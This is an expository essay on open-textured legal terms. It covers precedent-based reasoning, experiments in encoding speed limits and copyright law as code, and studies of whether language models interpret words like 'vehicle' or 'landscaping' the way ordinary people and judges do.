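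The next ruling has similar side effects. Suppose the warden excludes the fast mobility scooter only because it is fast. That ranks "fast" above "narrow" and "mobility aid" together, and so above "narrow" alone. A fast, narrow bicycle is now a vehicle too, although nobody was considering bicycles. If the warden had given "motor and fast" as the reason, the bicycle's status would still be open.

"Fast" is also a matter of degree. If the wardens treat speed as a dimension, they don't have to say where "fast" begins. If the wheelchair's top speed was 6 kilometres an hour, they must admit any similar mobility scooter that goes no faster. If they later exclude one at 15, only speeds between 6 and 15 remain open, and each new ruling in that range will narrow it. Drafters who set a threshold have to choose the whole boundary at once. Combining degrees with reasons is harder than this example suggests,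 though, and Prakken criticises Horty's and Adam Rigoni's versions before proposing an alternative.

### Is this really different from a definition?

Many lawyers would instead say that the first ruling made a rule, "anything fast with a motor is a vehicle", and that a warden who admits the fast mobility scooter adds "unless it is a mobility aid". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on the work of A. W. B. Simpson, held that a court may change an earlier rule in this way only if the change makes the rule narrower and the new rule still gives the same result in the cases decided under the old one.

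Horty (2025) shows that this view and the reason model are equivalent. Courts that narrow rules under Raz's two conditions are free to reach the same decisions as courts that keep their rankings consistent. He also restates the reason model with defeasible rules. So the wardens are, in effect, writing a partial definition of "vehicle" one exception at a time. They differ from a legislature mainly in that they write each exception after a machine has arrived at the gate.

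Horty thinks people reason like this all the time outside the courts. A mother who bans toys at dinner might let her son keep a colouring book because it is quiet, even though he plays with it. If his sister then brings a quiet sticker book, she can reasonably expect the same answer, but if the book plays a tune, their mother can give that as a reason to refuse. The family learns more about what counts as a "toy" at dinner without defining the word.

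Horty proposes that open-textured predicates in ordinary language work similarly, with earlier classifications in place of earlier judgments. According to the University of Maryland's *Philosophy Work in Progress* (2022), which announced a talk by Horty on the idea, Noam Chomsky and others have used open texture to argue that sentences do not determine their truth conditions. On Horty's account, a word can constrain its users without a complete set of conditions for applying it. The account also gives the right result for Waismann's cat. Speakers remain free to call it a cat or not, because no earlier use of "cat" ranked a purr and whiskers against a gigantic size or a return from the dead.

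The comparison with courts is weaker on authority. A warden has to follow the wheelchair ruling, but a speaker who dislikes how a friend used "vehicle" yesterday can usually ignore it. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good decisions. If the second warden had kept the wheelchair out because of its motor, the slow mobility scooter would have to stay out as well. Two parks with identical bylaws could therefore end up counting quite different machines as vehicles, depending on which arrived first and who was on duty.

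### The right answers from the wrong conditions

In both HYPO and the reason model, a person must choose what to compare. Neural networks seemed to avoid this step, because training adjusts their weights until their outputs match a set of decided cases. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) tested whether a network that predicts decisions well has also learned what those decisions depend on.

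Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
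6. The hospital is within a certain distance (50 miles) for an in-patient, or beyond it for an out-patient.

These conditions are precise, so the problem resembled an open-textured one only because the networks were not given the conditions. Each claimant had 64 features, of which 52 were irrelevant. Three networks of different sizes trained on 2,400 cases, half of them valid claims, and then classified 2,000 new ones with 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% accuracy. Bench-Capon also tried blurring the conditions and got broadly the same results.

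Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks did not use age and would have paid the benefit to a child. The third used age but set the limit far too low. None of the three used the distance to the hospital.

The networks could score 99% without learning all six conditions because most of the invalid claims failed several conditions at once. Suppose there are 1,200 invalid claims, with 200 designed to fail each condition, and a network has learned only four of the six. It rejects the 800 claims designed to fail those four. Each of the other 400 has a roughly even chance of failing each of the four by accident, so only about one in sixteen, or 25 claims, satisfies all four and is wrongly accepted. If the network also accepts all 1,200 valid claims, it classifies 2,375 of the 2,400 claims correctly, or 99%.

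On claims that failed only one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would score about 83% on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, so these networks had probably not fully learned the other four either. Bench-Capon retrained the networks on invalid claims that each failed a single condition. The two that learned successfully scored about 98% on such claims, but they still treated women as pensioners at 45 and men at 50.

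Almost thirty years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2022) and added tests that isolated the age and distance conditions. The figures below are the paper's average accuracies for the smallest network. "Mixed" means an invalid claim could fail several conditions.

| Training cases | Mixed failures | Single failures | Age test | Distance test |
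|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the last two tests. Using twenty times as many ordinary cases helped only a little, but using better-chosen cases helped a great deal. When the researchers removed the irrelevant features and the other four conditions, the networks learned the age and distance conditions almost perfectly, so these were not too complicated for them.

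Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) found a similar problem with real law. Dutch law requires people to repair damage they have wrongfully caused, under conditions that the researchers encoded with ten yes-or-no features. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. One condition is that the act must be *imputable* to the person, which means roughly that the person is answerable for it. When only this condition failed, the largest network still predicted a duty to repair about 87.5% of the time.

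All these networks were tiny by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how often a large modern model makes such mistakes. But the arithmetic about overlapping failures applies to a model of any size. High accuracy on typical cases can't show that a system has learned every condition if most cases can be decided without some of them. Bench-Capon found the missing conditions only because he had written them. We can't build a complete set of tests for the conditions of "vehicle" if nobody knows what they are.

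### Who decides what counts as a factor?

Someone therefore still has to say which features matter. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, describes using machine learning to detect the factors in a case and a system based on precedents to explain the outcome from those factors. Even a good list of factors may not predict decisions. *JusticeBot* (2023), which presents a method for building legal tools for the public, reports that a machine-learning model struggled to predict the outcomes of new cases from factors that people had marked. Its own method uses past cases to show users how judges have applied a criterion.

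Factors can be open-textured too. The wheelchair ruling depends on the term "mobility aid", so if a visitor who can't walk far arrives in a golf cart, a warden has to decide whether the cart is a mobility aid before using the ruling. This repeats the classification step. Earlier rulings on "mobility aid" might help, and CATO, a successor to HYPO that taught law students to argue, arranged its factors in a hierarchy under broader legal issues. But somebody still has to apply the factors at the bottom of any hierarchy, and to distinguish a factor that is absent from one that nobody checked.

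Heydari and Leowald, who apply Horty's account to a motorised scooter, expect open texture to narrow as precedents accumulate. They are right if the list of factors is fixed. Six factors allow only 64 combinations, so wardens who kept ruling on undecided ones would eventually run out. But a seventh factor raises the number to 128. Suppose the batteries in some slow mobility scooters turn out to catch fire. The wheelchair ruling forced the wardens to admit these scooters, but no one weighed "mobility aid" against a risk of fire in that case, so the wardens can now decide either way.

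Horty's consistency requirement doesn't determine whether a newly noticed feature should count as a factor. A warden who wanted to exclude a scooter could argue that it differs from the wheelchair because it is red. Everyone would reject this argument, but they would be relying on their sense of what the rule is for, since the earlier rulings don't cover colour.

Sometimes people can't list a factor because it has never occurred separately from another. Before in vitro fertilisation, courts could have decided many disputes about who was a child's mother without ranking birth against genetics, so the first court to hear a dispute between a surrogate and an egg donor would have been free to choose either woman.

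## What happens when people turn real laws into code

A court can wait for a dispute, such as one between a surrogate and an egg donor, before it interprets a term, but people who turn a whole statute into code have to deal with every term in advance. It helps them to know how many terms will be hard to encode. Some researchers have tried to count these terms, and others have asked several people to encode the same law and compared the results.

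### Counting open-textured words

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, use "open texture" much more broadly than Waismann did. They include vagueness, ambiguity and disputes about values such as justice, since any of these can hold up a programmer. They also treat open texture as a matter of degree, and picture each word on a lever that can tip towards or away from "open-textured". The forces on the lever are the wording itself, the resources (such as money and time for a lawsuit) that people bring to challenge the word's accepted meaning, and the merit of the challenge, which the paper links to how much society cares about the question.

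Even a phrase as apparently clear as "while driving" can need interpretation. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether it covered someone who unbuckled a seat belt at a red light and buckled it again, and held that it did. In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant challenged a ticket for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two people in them. The wording of the traffic rule had not changed, but she argued that if foetuses had a new status in abortion law after the end of *Roe v. Wade*, they should have it in traffic law too.

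The experiment tested only the wording of the laws. Twenty law students in Maastricht worked in ten pairs on four European texts, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Convention on Human Rights. Both members of a pair read the same 5,000 or so words and listed those they considered open-textured. They used four questions as a guide, such as whether a word had a wide range of meanings or expressed a value, and rated each word's open texture from 1 to 5. In a second round, each student saw the words that only their partner had listed and decided which to add to their own list.

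The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.24 in the first round and 0.70 in the second. The first figure seems to better show how differently two people read a law, because in the second round the students were responding to each other's lists. To check that the students had not accepted words carelessly, the researchers compared the reasons students gave in each round and found nearly the same mix. But a student who accepted almost every suggestion and then chose a plausible reason could have produced that mix too.

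When both students had listed a word, their ratings of it differed by an average of about 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Guitton and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, which is generous, since two people who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6 on average.

The share of a law's clauses that contain open-textured words depends heavily on whose judgment counts. For the GDPR, the share was 48% if both members of a pair had to list a word independently, 65% with the list from the second round, and 74.8% if one student's suspicion was enough. Across all four texts, 65.9% of clauses contained a word from the second-round list, and 59.9% contained a word from a list that two students and two of the researchers had drawn up. The researchers chose texts that they expected to contain many such words, so the figures for a tax code might be much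 lower.

A flagged clause may still be easy to encode. Along with "human dignity", the list includes "month", which can mean anything from 28 to 31 days but which a programmer could define in one line. Some words that cause trouble later are missing. The researchers describe how the EU's highest court extended the GDPR term "controller" to organisations that set the parameters for processing personal data but don't process any themselves, yet neither of their final lists includes the term. Readers can spot a word that is already disputed, but they are much less likely to spot the kind that interested Waismann, which looks settled until an unusual case arises.

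In later work, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, use large language models to find these terms. A model could read far more text than twenty students, but someone still has to check its answers against human ones, and the earlier work suggests that the human answers will depend a good deal on who is asked.

### Fifty-two ways to enforce a speed limit

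Programmers can get very different results from encoding the same speed limit, which should be about the easiest law to automate. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they asked 52 programmers each to write a program independently that would count speeding violations and issue mock tickets, using data from a car's sensor during an hour-long commute. The programs' results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every reading above the limit.

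Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks for the task. The car was a Toyota Prius, and a second file supplied the speed limits. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law", and another to implement its intent. A third received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences between programs.

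To see how such a range is possible, suppose the limit is 55 miles an hour and the sensor takes a reading every second. The car does 57 for ten seconds, 54 for two seconds and 58 for eight seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 18 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One ticket for the whole journey | 1 |
| One ticket for each stretch more than 5 miles an hour above the limit | 0 |

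All four programs use the same speeds and classify the same readings as above 55, but the first three differ in what they count as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun normally measures a driver once and writes one ticket, so the question seldom came up when the limit was enforced by hand. Nobody had needed to state the assumption that each driver is measured once. Continuous measurement made it false, much as surrogacy did with an unstated assumption behind the word "mother". The disagreement is therefore a real case of open texture in the term "offence", even though the rule seemed to contain only a number.

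The fourth program differs because its programmer accepts that 58 is above 55 but doesn't think the driver deserves a ticket. Most officers allow a margin of 5 to 10 miles an hour, according to Ars Technica. This makes some sense because hills pushed the Prius over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. A programmer couldn't find this tolerance in any definition of "speed", because it is part of how people enforce the law.

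Shay's team returned to the subject in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). They argue that programs force people to make all contextual decisions beforehand. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that a government that automates one of these should keep people, and some inefficiency, in the others. For example, if cameras detect every speeding car, an officer might review each case before anyone is fined. They accept that automation could reduce bias and make decisions more consistent. An officer's review would give up some of that benefit. A published margin of 5 miles an hour over the limit, which would be the same for every driver, would preserve more of it, but couldn't make an exception for the man driving an injured child to hospital.

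### Three encodings of one copyright act

The West Point students had no legal training, which might explain some of their differences. For *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues used three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding laws. In the first week, each independently encoded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 that let people use protected works for purposes such as research, parody and reporting the news. In the second week, they encoded three others, on what copyright is and who infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

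The coders used Turnip, a language that implements a defeasible logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Coders write rules in it by combining *atoms*, statements that are either true or false. Before the second week's coding, the three coders met for two hours to agree on key atoms.

The researchers calculated the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number in the two. If one coder writes 60 atoms and another writes 40, and they share 25, the similarity is 25/50, or 50%. The researchers did the same for rules. Then they cleaned up the files, mostly by standardising the spelling and tense of names, and calculated the similarity again.

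| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The three people shared no rules at all in the first week, but much of the difference came from names rather than disagreement about the law, since cleaning alone raised the similarity of their atoms from about 4% to 40%. The meeting probably helped as well, though the second week's sections may have been easier to encode the same way.

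The coders also divided the text differently, writing 60, 47 and 106 atoms for the same four sections. One used a single atom for the purpose "research or study", while another used eight to separate research from study and lecturing from teaching. An Australian court had considered "research" and "study" separately, so the finer division seems closer to the law. In another section, one coder wrote "not a computer program" into a rule, and another wrote a separate exception that overrides the rule. These versions should give the same answers, but the comparison counts them as different.

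At least one difference was more serious. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two of the coders included an obligation to consider these matters, and the third left it out. The word "shall" was easy to miss, but it was not open-textured here, since Australian lawyers know it as a sign of duty.

The Act contains open-textured phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgement of the work" and "the ordinary course of a business". The coders often handled these in the same way, making the phrase an atom, marking it with an asterisk and noting that a person would have to interpret it. If all three do this for "sufficient acknowledgement", their encodings match perfectly, although none of them specifies how much acknowledgement is sufficient. Encodings can therefore score high on similarity even when the text has a great deal of open texture. A low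 score may reflect little more than differences in spelling.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a second experiment with the same Act. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned to build atoms by picking out a sentence's subject, predicate, object and any qualifier. With training and monitoring from the researchers, the groups' atoms were 88.9% similar and their rules were 86.7% similar. Both figures rose above 97% when the researchers also matched atoms and rules that differed in form but had the same meaning. The groups then encoded other sections independently. The similarity of their rules fell to 18.05%, or 37.5% when the researchers also matched rules by meaning.

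Supervision may have taught both groups the same reading of the Act even if that reading is wrong. Under the Act, copyright is the exclusive right to do certain things "unless the contrary intention appears", which seems to mean unless another part of the Act uses the word differently. The paper's worked example encodes this as a rule that no copyright subsists in the work if a contrary intention appears. That rule is probably wrong, but two groups who had learned it would still agree completely.

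### How much room to leave when overtaking

An asterisk works in a program for lawyers, who can stop and look up the cases, but a self-driving car can't do that. Witt and colleagues mention that researchers have used the same kind of logic to check automated vehicles' manoeuvres against traffic rules. Such a system has to turn phrases about safety into something sensors can measure.

Queensland's road rules show two ways this can happen. Section 144 requires a driver to pass another vehicle at a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision. For bicycles, section 144A says what a sufficient distance is. A motorist must leave at least 1 metre where the speed limit is 60 kilometres an hour or less, and at least 1.5 metres where it is higher. A programmer can copy these numbers:

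> SufficientDistance(x, y) if Bicycle(y) and SpeedLimit ≤ 60 and Gap(x, y) ≥ 1.
>
> SufficientDistance(x, y) if Bicycle(y) and SpeedLimit > 60 and Gap(x, y) ≥ 1.5.

The state set these thresholds when it made the rule, so a driver who leaves 1.2 metres on a slow street complies with section 144A, even if the cyclist wanted more room.

No such number exists for overtaking a lorry. Suppose an engineer sets the gap at 1 metre for all vehicles other than bicycles. That may be plenty for passing a tractor at walking pace but far too little for passing a caravan swaying in a crosswind. The engineer could make the gap depend on speed and wind, but would then have to choose more numbers. The engineer also lacks the state's authority, so if the car hits the caravan, the program's 1-metre requirement is no defence.

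A carmaker has an advantage over the programmers who issued mock tickets because its program doesn't have to find the exact boundary. The car can leave 2 metres wherever there is room and otherwise stay behind the lorry. This keeps it well within the clear cases, though some journeys will be slower. A camera program that fines drivers should act only when the gap was plainly too small, perhaps 20 centimetres at high speed. The two programs then use different thresholds for "sufficient distance", and neither threshold defines the phrase. A gap of 70 centimetres would be too small for the car's program, but the camera's program would not issue a fine for it.

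### Discretionary terms in government projects

Governments encode laws for purposes such as telling people which benefits they can claim. These projects are often called *rules as code*. Witt and colleagues distinguish two main approaches. A team can convert an existing law into code, or drafters can write a law and its code together. Supporters expect advantages such as less ambiguity, easier compliance and faster services, according to the 2025 paper on the Dhaka experiment.

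Coding a law while drafting it could remove some kinds of ambiguity. A clause of the Copyright Act refers to "the first-mentioned work", and a reader has to work backwards to find out which work that is. Drafters who were coding the clause as they wrote it would probably notice the problem and could fix it before the law passed. They could also replace "reasonable steps" with a list of steps, but the legislature may have chosen "reasonable" so that courts could deal with situations it had not foreseen. Witt and colleagues warn that wanting to encode laws could push drafters towards strict categories. They think it better to ask which laws suit encoding, and they favour those that are prescriptive and self-contained.

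Teams that convert an existing law can't redraft it. For discretionary terms, Witt and colleagues recommend flags like the coders' asterisks, and cautious names for results. For example, a program might report a "potential copyright infringement" and leave a court to decide whether infringement occurred. They also warn against treating a list that begins with "include" as complete. The Act names three matters that a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, but a judge might think a fourth is important, and a program limited to those three would exclude it.

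Someone still has to check the code, and in Australia a department can't ask a court in advance whether an encoding is correct, because the federal courts decide only actual disputes about somebody's rights or duties. The team can instead enter the facts of past cases and see whether the program reaches the same results as the courts. This test would have caught the obligation a coder left out only if the outcome of one of those cases had depended on it.

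Australia's best-known failure of automated administration, the welfare system known as *robodebt*, involved no discretionary term. The system compared people's benefit records with their tax records and demanded repayment when it calculated that they had been overpaid. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits with no income would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, even those when she was out of work. Under the law, her benefit depended on what she had actually earned in each fortnight, which a payslip could have shown. The government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and Witt and colleagues put the class action settlement at more than $1.8 billion.

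Flagging a term avoids that sort of false precision, but someone else then has to interpret it. If users of a gallery's copyright program must decide whether an acknowledgement is "sufficient", a lawyer may know which cases to read, but a volunteer will probably guess. The Dutch insolvency program that Boven, Behnke and Graus described in 2026 also leaves such questions outside its rules, but it uses language models to answer them.

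## Language models as judges of open-textured terms

A volunteer who can't tell whether an acknowledgement is "sufficient" can ask a language model without first defining the term, and so can a program. Given a description of the child's electric scooter and the words "no vehicles in the park", a model will answer within seconds, usually with reasons. Earlier programs had to rely on the user to say whether the scooter counted as a vehicle.

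The simplest way to use a model is to let the formal rules call it:

> Violation(x) if InPark(x) and ModelAnswer("Is x a vehicle under this rule?") = yes.

The program first looks for a stored fact or a definition that settles whether the scooter is a vehicle. If it finds none, it sends the model the text of the rule and a description of the scooter, converts the reply into Vehicle(scooter) or its negation, and continues the deduction. The 1986 nationality program had the same structure, except that a person answered the question.

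A model can answer far more questions than a clerk, and often better. But if neither the use of "vehicle" nor the facts settle the matter, the answer is still a choice, and it now depends on which model the programmer picks and how the question is worded. The choice of model can matter a great deal. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models advised people on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and they could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The experiment tested advice about what to do rather than judgments about what a word covers, but relying on either model would mean taking a side in an old dispute among lawyers.

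### Which cases should go to the model?

*Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law* (Hude, 2025) proposes a program, based on Hart's ideas, in which encoded rules would decide the easy cases. The program would call a language model only when the rules "run out". Hude plans to try this on tests of tax residence. A program can count the days somebody spent in a country, but it might need a model to judge where their closest personal ties are. The proposal is for a doctoral project and has no results yet.

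This approach is attractive because anyone could trace most outcomes to a written rule. But the program has to detect when the rules don't settle a case, which was already the difficulty for Gardner's program. If a definition is too broad, the program will settle some doubtful cases without using the model. Someone also has to enter the facts in easy cases. If a model does this by reading a taxpayer's letter, it does some of the classification in those cases too.

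In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) suggest almost the opposite division. They repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The legal question was whether people "aid and abet" a crime only if they specifically direct their help towards it. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, and others received one that didn't. The experimenters also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which they considered legally irrelevant.

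Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times with GPT-4o, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. Law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then tried newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and in 12 of the 14 reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

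Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, and argue that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless we think that students are better judges too. That doesn't follow, because professionals may be better judges overall and still be wrong to let a defendant's remorse affect a question about aiding and abetting. The experiment also supplied a precedent on the disputed point, so it didn't test how a model decides when nothing in the law settles a term. Posner and Saran conclude that AI might resolve low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges. Hude would instead use ordinary code for those disputes and a language model for the rest.

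### What judges have asked chatbots

Some American judges have already asked language models what words mean. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an injury claim involving an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked them about "physically restrained", because the court had to decide whether a robber physically restrains people by pointing a gun at them. He described both queries in concurring opinions, which judges write separately when they agree with the court's result.

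*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Newsom's main reason, which is that models learn from an enormous range of text, from novels to "gossip rags and comment threads", so they might predict how ordinary people use words. In the second case he described them more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a case from Washington, D.C., in which Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. Deahl wanted to test a claim about common knowledge, not to find the meaning of a word.

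Newsom's argument has a gap, because a model that has learned from a great deal of ordinary language may be good at using the word "landscaping" but not at reporting how other people use it. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models mostly imitate what people have written about words, for example in dictionaries and online discussions. Such a model might still give the right answer, but the only way to find out is to compare its answers with people's.

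### Nine ways to ask the same question

Posner and Saran report that Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT in 2024 whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects were vehicles, and that its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well.

Purushothama and colleagues ran a larger test with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS navigation system in his car. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policies covered such losses, and each scenario had about 30 answers. The researchers gave the scenarios to 15 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, and worded the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree with the following statement".

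Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Models reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario (15 models and 138 scenarios). GPT-4, the most consistent model, reached the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 scenarios, but under all nine in only 5.

This test is a little harsh. People also struggle with sentences like "do you disagree that John is not covered", as the researchers admit, and the human participants had answered only a plain question. But simpler changes also affected the models' answers, and even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of the combinations. A lawyer who wants a particular answer could keep rewording the question until a model gives it. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, by Waldon,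 Schneider and colleagues, examined Newsom's two cases, and Purushothama and colleagues describe how subtle changes to his queries produced the opposite answers.

The comparison with people was more favourable, though still mixed. With the plain question, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered (an R² of 0.60). No other model did better, and most did much worse. Even a perfect predictor would score below 100%, because a share based on 30 people is uncertain by several percentage points. With the best possible cutoff for its probabilities, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

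One of GPT-4's mistakes concerned Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from an internal source. GPT-4's output strongly favoured covering the loss, but only 17% of people did, probably because paint isn't water.

Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of one in six makes a model useless for this purpose, but that depends on how often judges err without one. They report that Eric Martínez, using terms from real American cases, found that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track what ordinary people think at least as well as courts do. If that is right, a judge who relies on intuition may make just as many mistakes. But judges' mistakes would vary from court to court, while a popular model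 could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

These results come from models that are now old, and the researchers chose mostly models with little training beyond their initial training on text. They describe a 2026 follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two members of their own group, which tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't correlate well with people's. So newer models may have largely overcome the inconsistency while still judging differently from people.

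Models may be better suited to explaining how courts have already interpreted a legal term. In 2025, Kangcheng Luo and colleagues had models read earlier judgments and write an explanation of a term, including the conditions under which it applies. Purushothama and colleagues report that the results were comparable to those of human experts. Because the system collects existing interpretations, it would help a warden find the ruling on wheelchairs but would not settle how to treat a scooter if no court had ruled on one.

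### Twenty-six models on what is reasonable

In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asked whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites it among proposals to let models stand in for human jurors.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) report the most recent large comparison of human and model answers. They used Tobia's 13 questions about reasonable amounts and added 12 more. About half of their 500 participants gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The researchers also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question, and told them to reply with a number and no reasoning.

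The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Only four of these differences were very large. The table gives the median answers to some of those 23 questions.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
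| Weeks of waiting before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |

Patel and colleagues see a tendency in the models to favour governments and companies. The models may instead have been recalling legal rules, since American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the researchers had asked for the "legally reasonable" quantity. If so, the models answered a question about the law, while the human participants answered as ordinary people. Under either explanation, the models' answers would mislead a judge who wanted to know what ordinary people think.

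On most questions, the models also agreed with one another much more than people did, though their answers on immigrant detention varied more than people's. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while half of the human answers were $75 or more away from the human median. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. A program that always gets 24 hours from its model is in effect applying a fixed rule, not a standard.

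Overall, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates than to those of other participants. The researchers call for more work before anyone relies on these differences.

### One answer to a contested question

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that a problem would remain even if a future model matched the majority every time. The paper defines *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. It uses "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

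In the paper's trampoline example, "landscaping" could mean changing how the land looks, maintaining plants, or altering an outdoor space more generally. A judge would normally compare these meanings and give reasons for choosing one, which the losing side could challenge on appeal. A chatbot answered that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered part of landscaping" and explained why. Anyone who took this answer as a fact about English would not see the other meanings or notice that one had been chosen. According to the paper, the choice then passes from a judge, who must justify it in public, to a company that trained a model.

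There is also a smaller problem with the chatbot's wording. It said the work "can be considered" landscaping, but the insurance dispute depended on whether most people would call it landscaping. The first test is easier to pass, much as crutches passed Tobia's dictionary test for a vehicle.

Agreement among models would not answer this argument, and could make the problem harder to see. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a study in which a panel of models applied the principles Anthropic uses to train its own models. The panel disagreed about one of these principles, choosing what is best for humanity, in 85% of the scenarios. The researchers who ran the study wanted clearer rules to reduce the disagreement, but the paper treats it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too, which unanimous answers would have hidden.

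People often settle contested terms too, and the paper accepts that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. It argues that models differ from people because they answer so many questions so cheaply, users tend to treat their answers as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging them. These points apply only weakly to Newsom, who published his queries and drew much criticism. They apply better to an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law had prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under that description. If ChatGPT answered only "yes" or "no", that would decide whether the Bible stayed on the shelf, and the librarian would not learn from the answer that the question was open.

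### Reporting the disagreement

One reply is that a model's uncertainty can be useful information. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that measuring this uncertainty can help lawyers decide when to use a model and when to be sceptical. Jonathan Choi tested models on 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract questions, and the paper criticises his study for reporting how much the answers varied but not how often the verdict changed. The difference matters because a model's probability of "covered" can move between 0.6 and 0.9 without changing the verdict.

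Better *calibration* would help too. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. For an open-textured term, it isn't obvious what outcome a model's probabilities should be checked against. If half of all visitors would call the scooter a vehicle, a model could be calibrated to their answers by returning 50%. It would be a mistake to read that accurate measure of disagreement as a 50% chance that the scooter really is a vehicle. Purushothama and colleagues also warn against treating the probabilities inside current models as measures of confidence. Patel and colleagues found that models often repeat one figure where people give many, so asking a model 20 times is not like polling 20 people.

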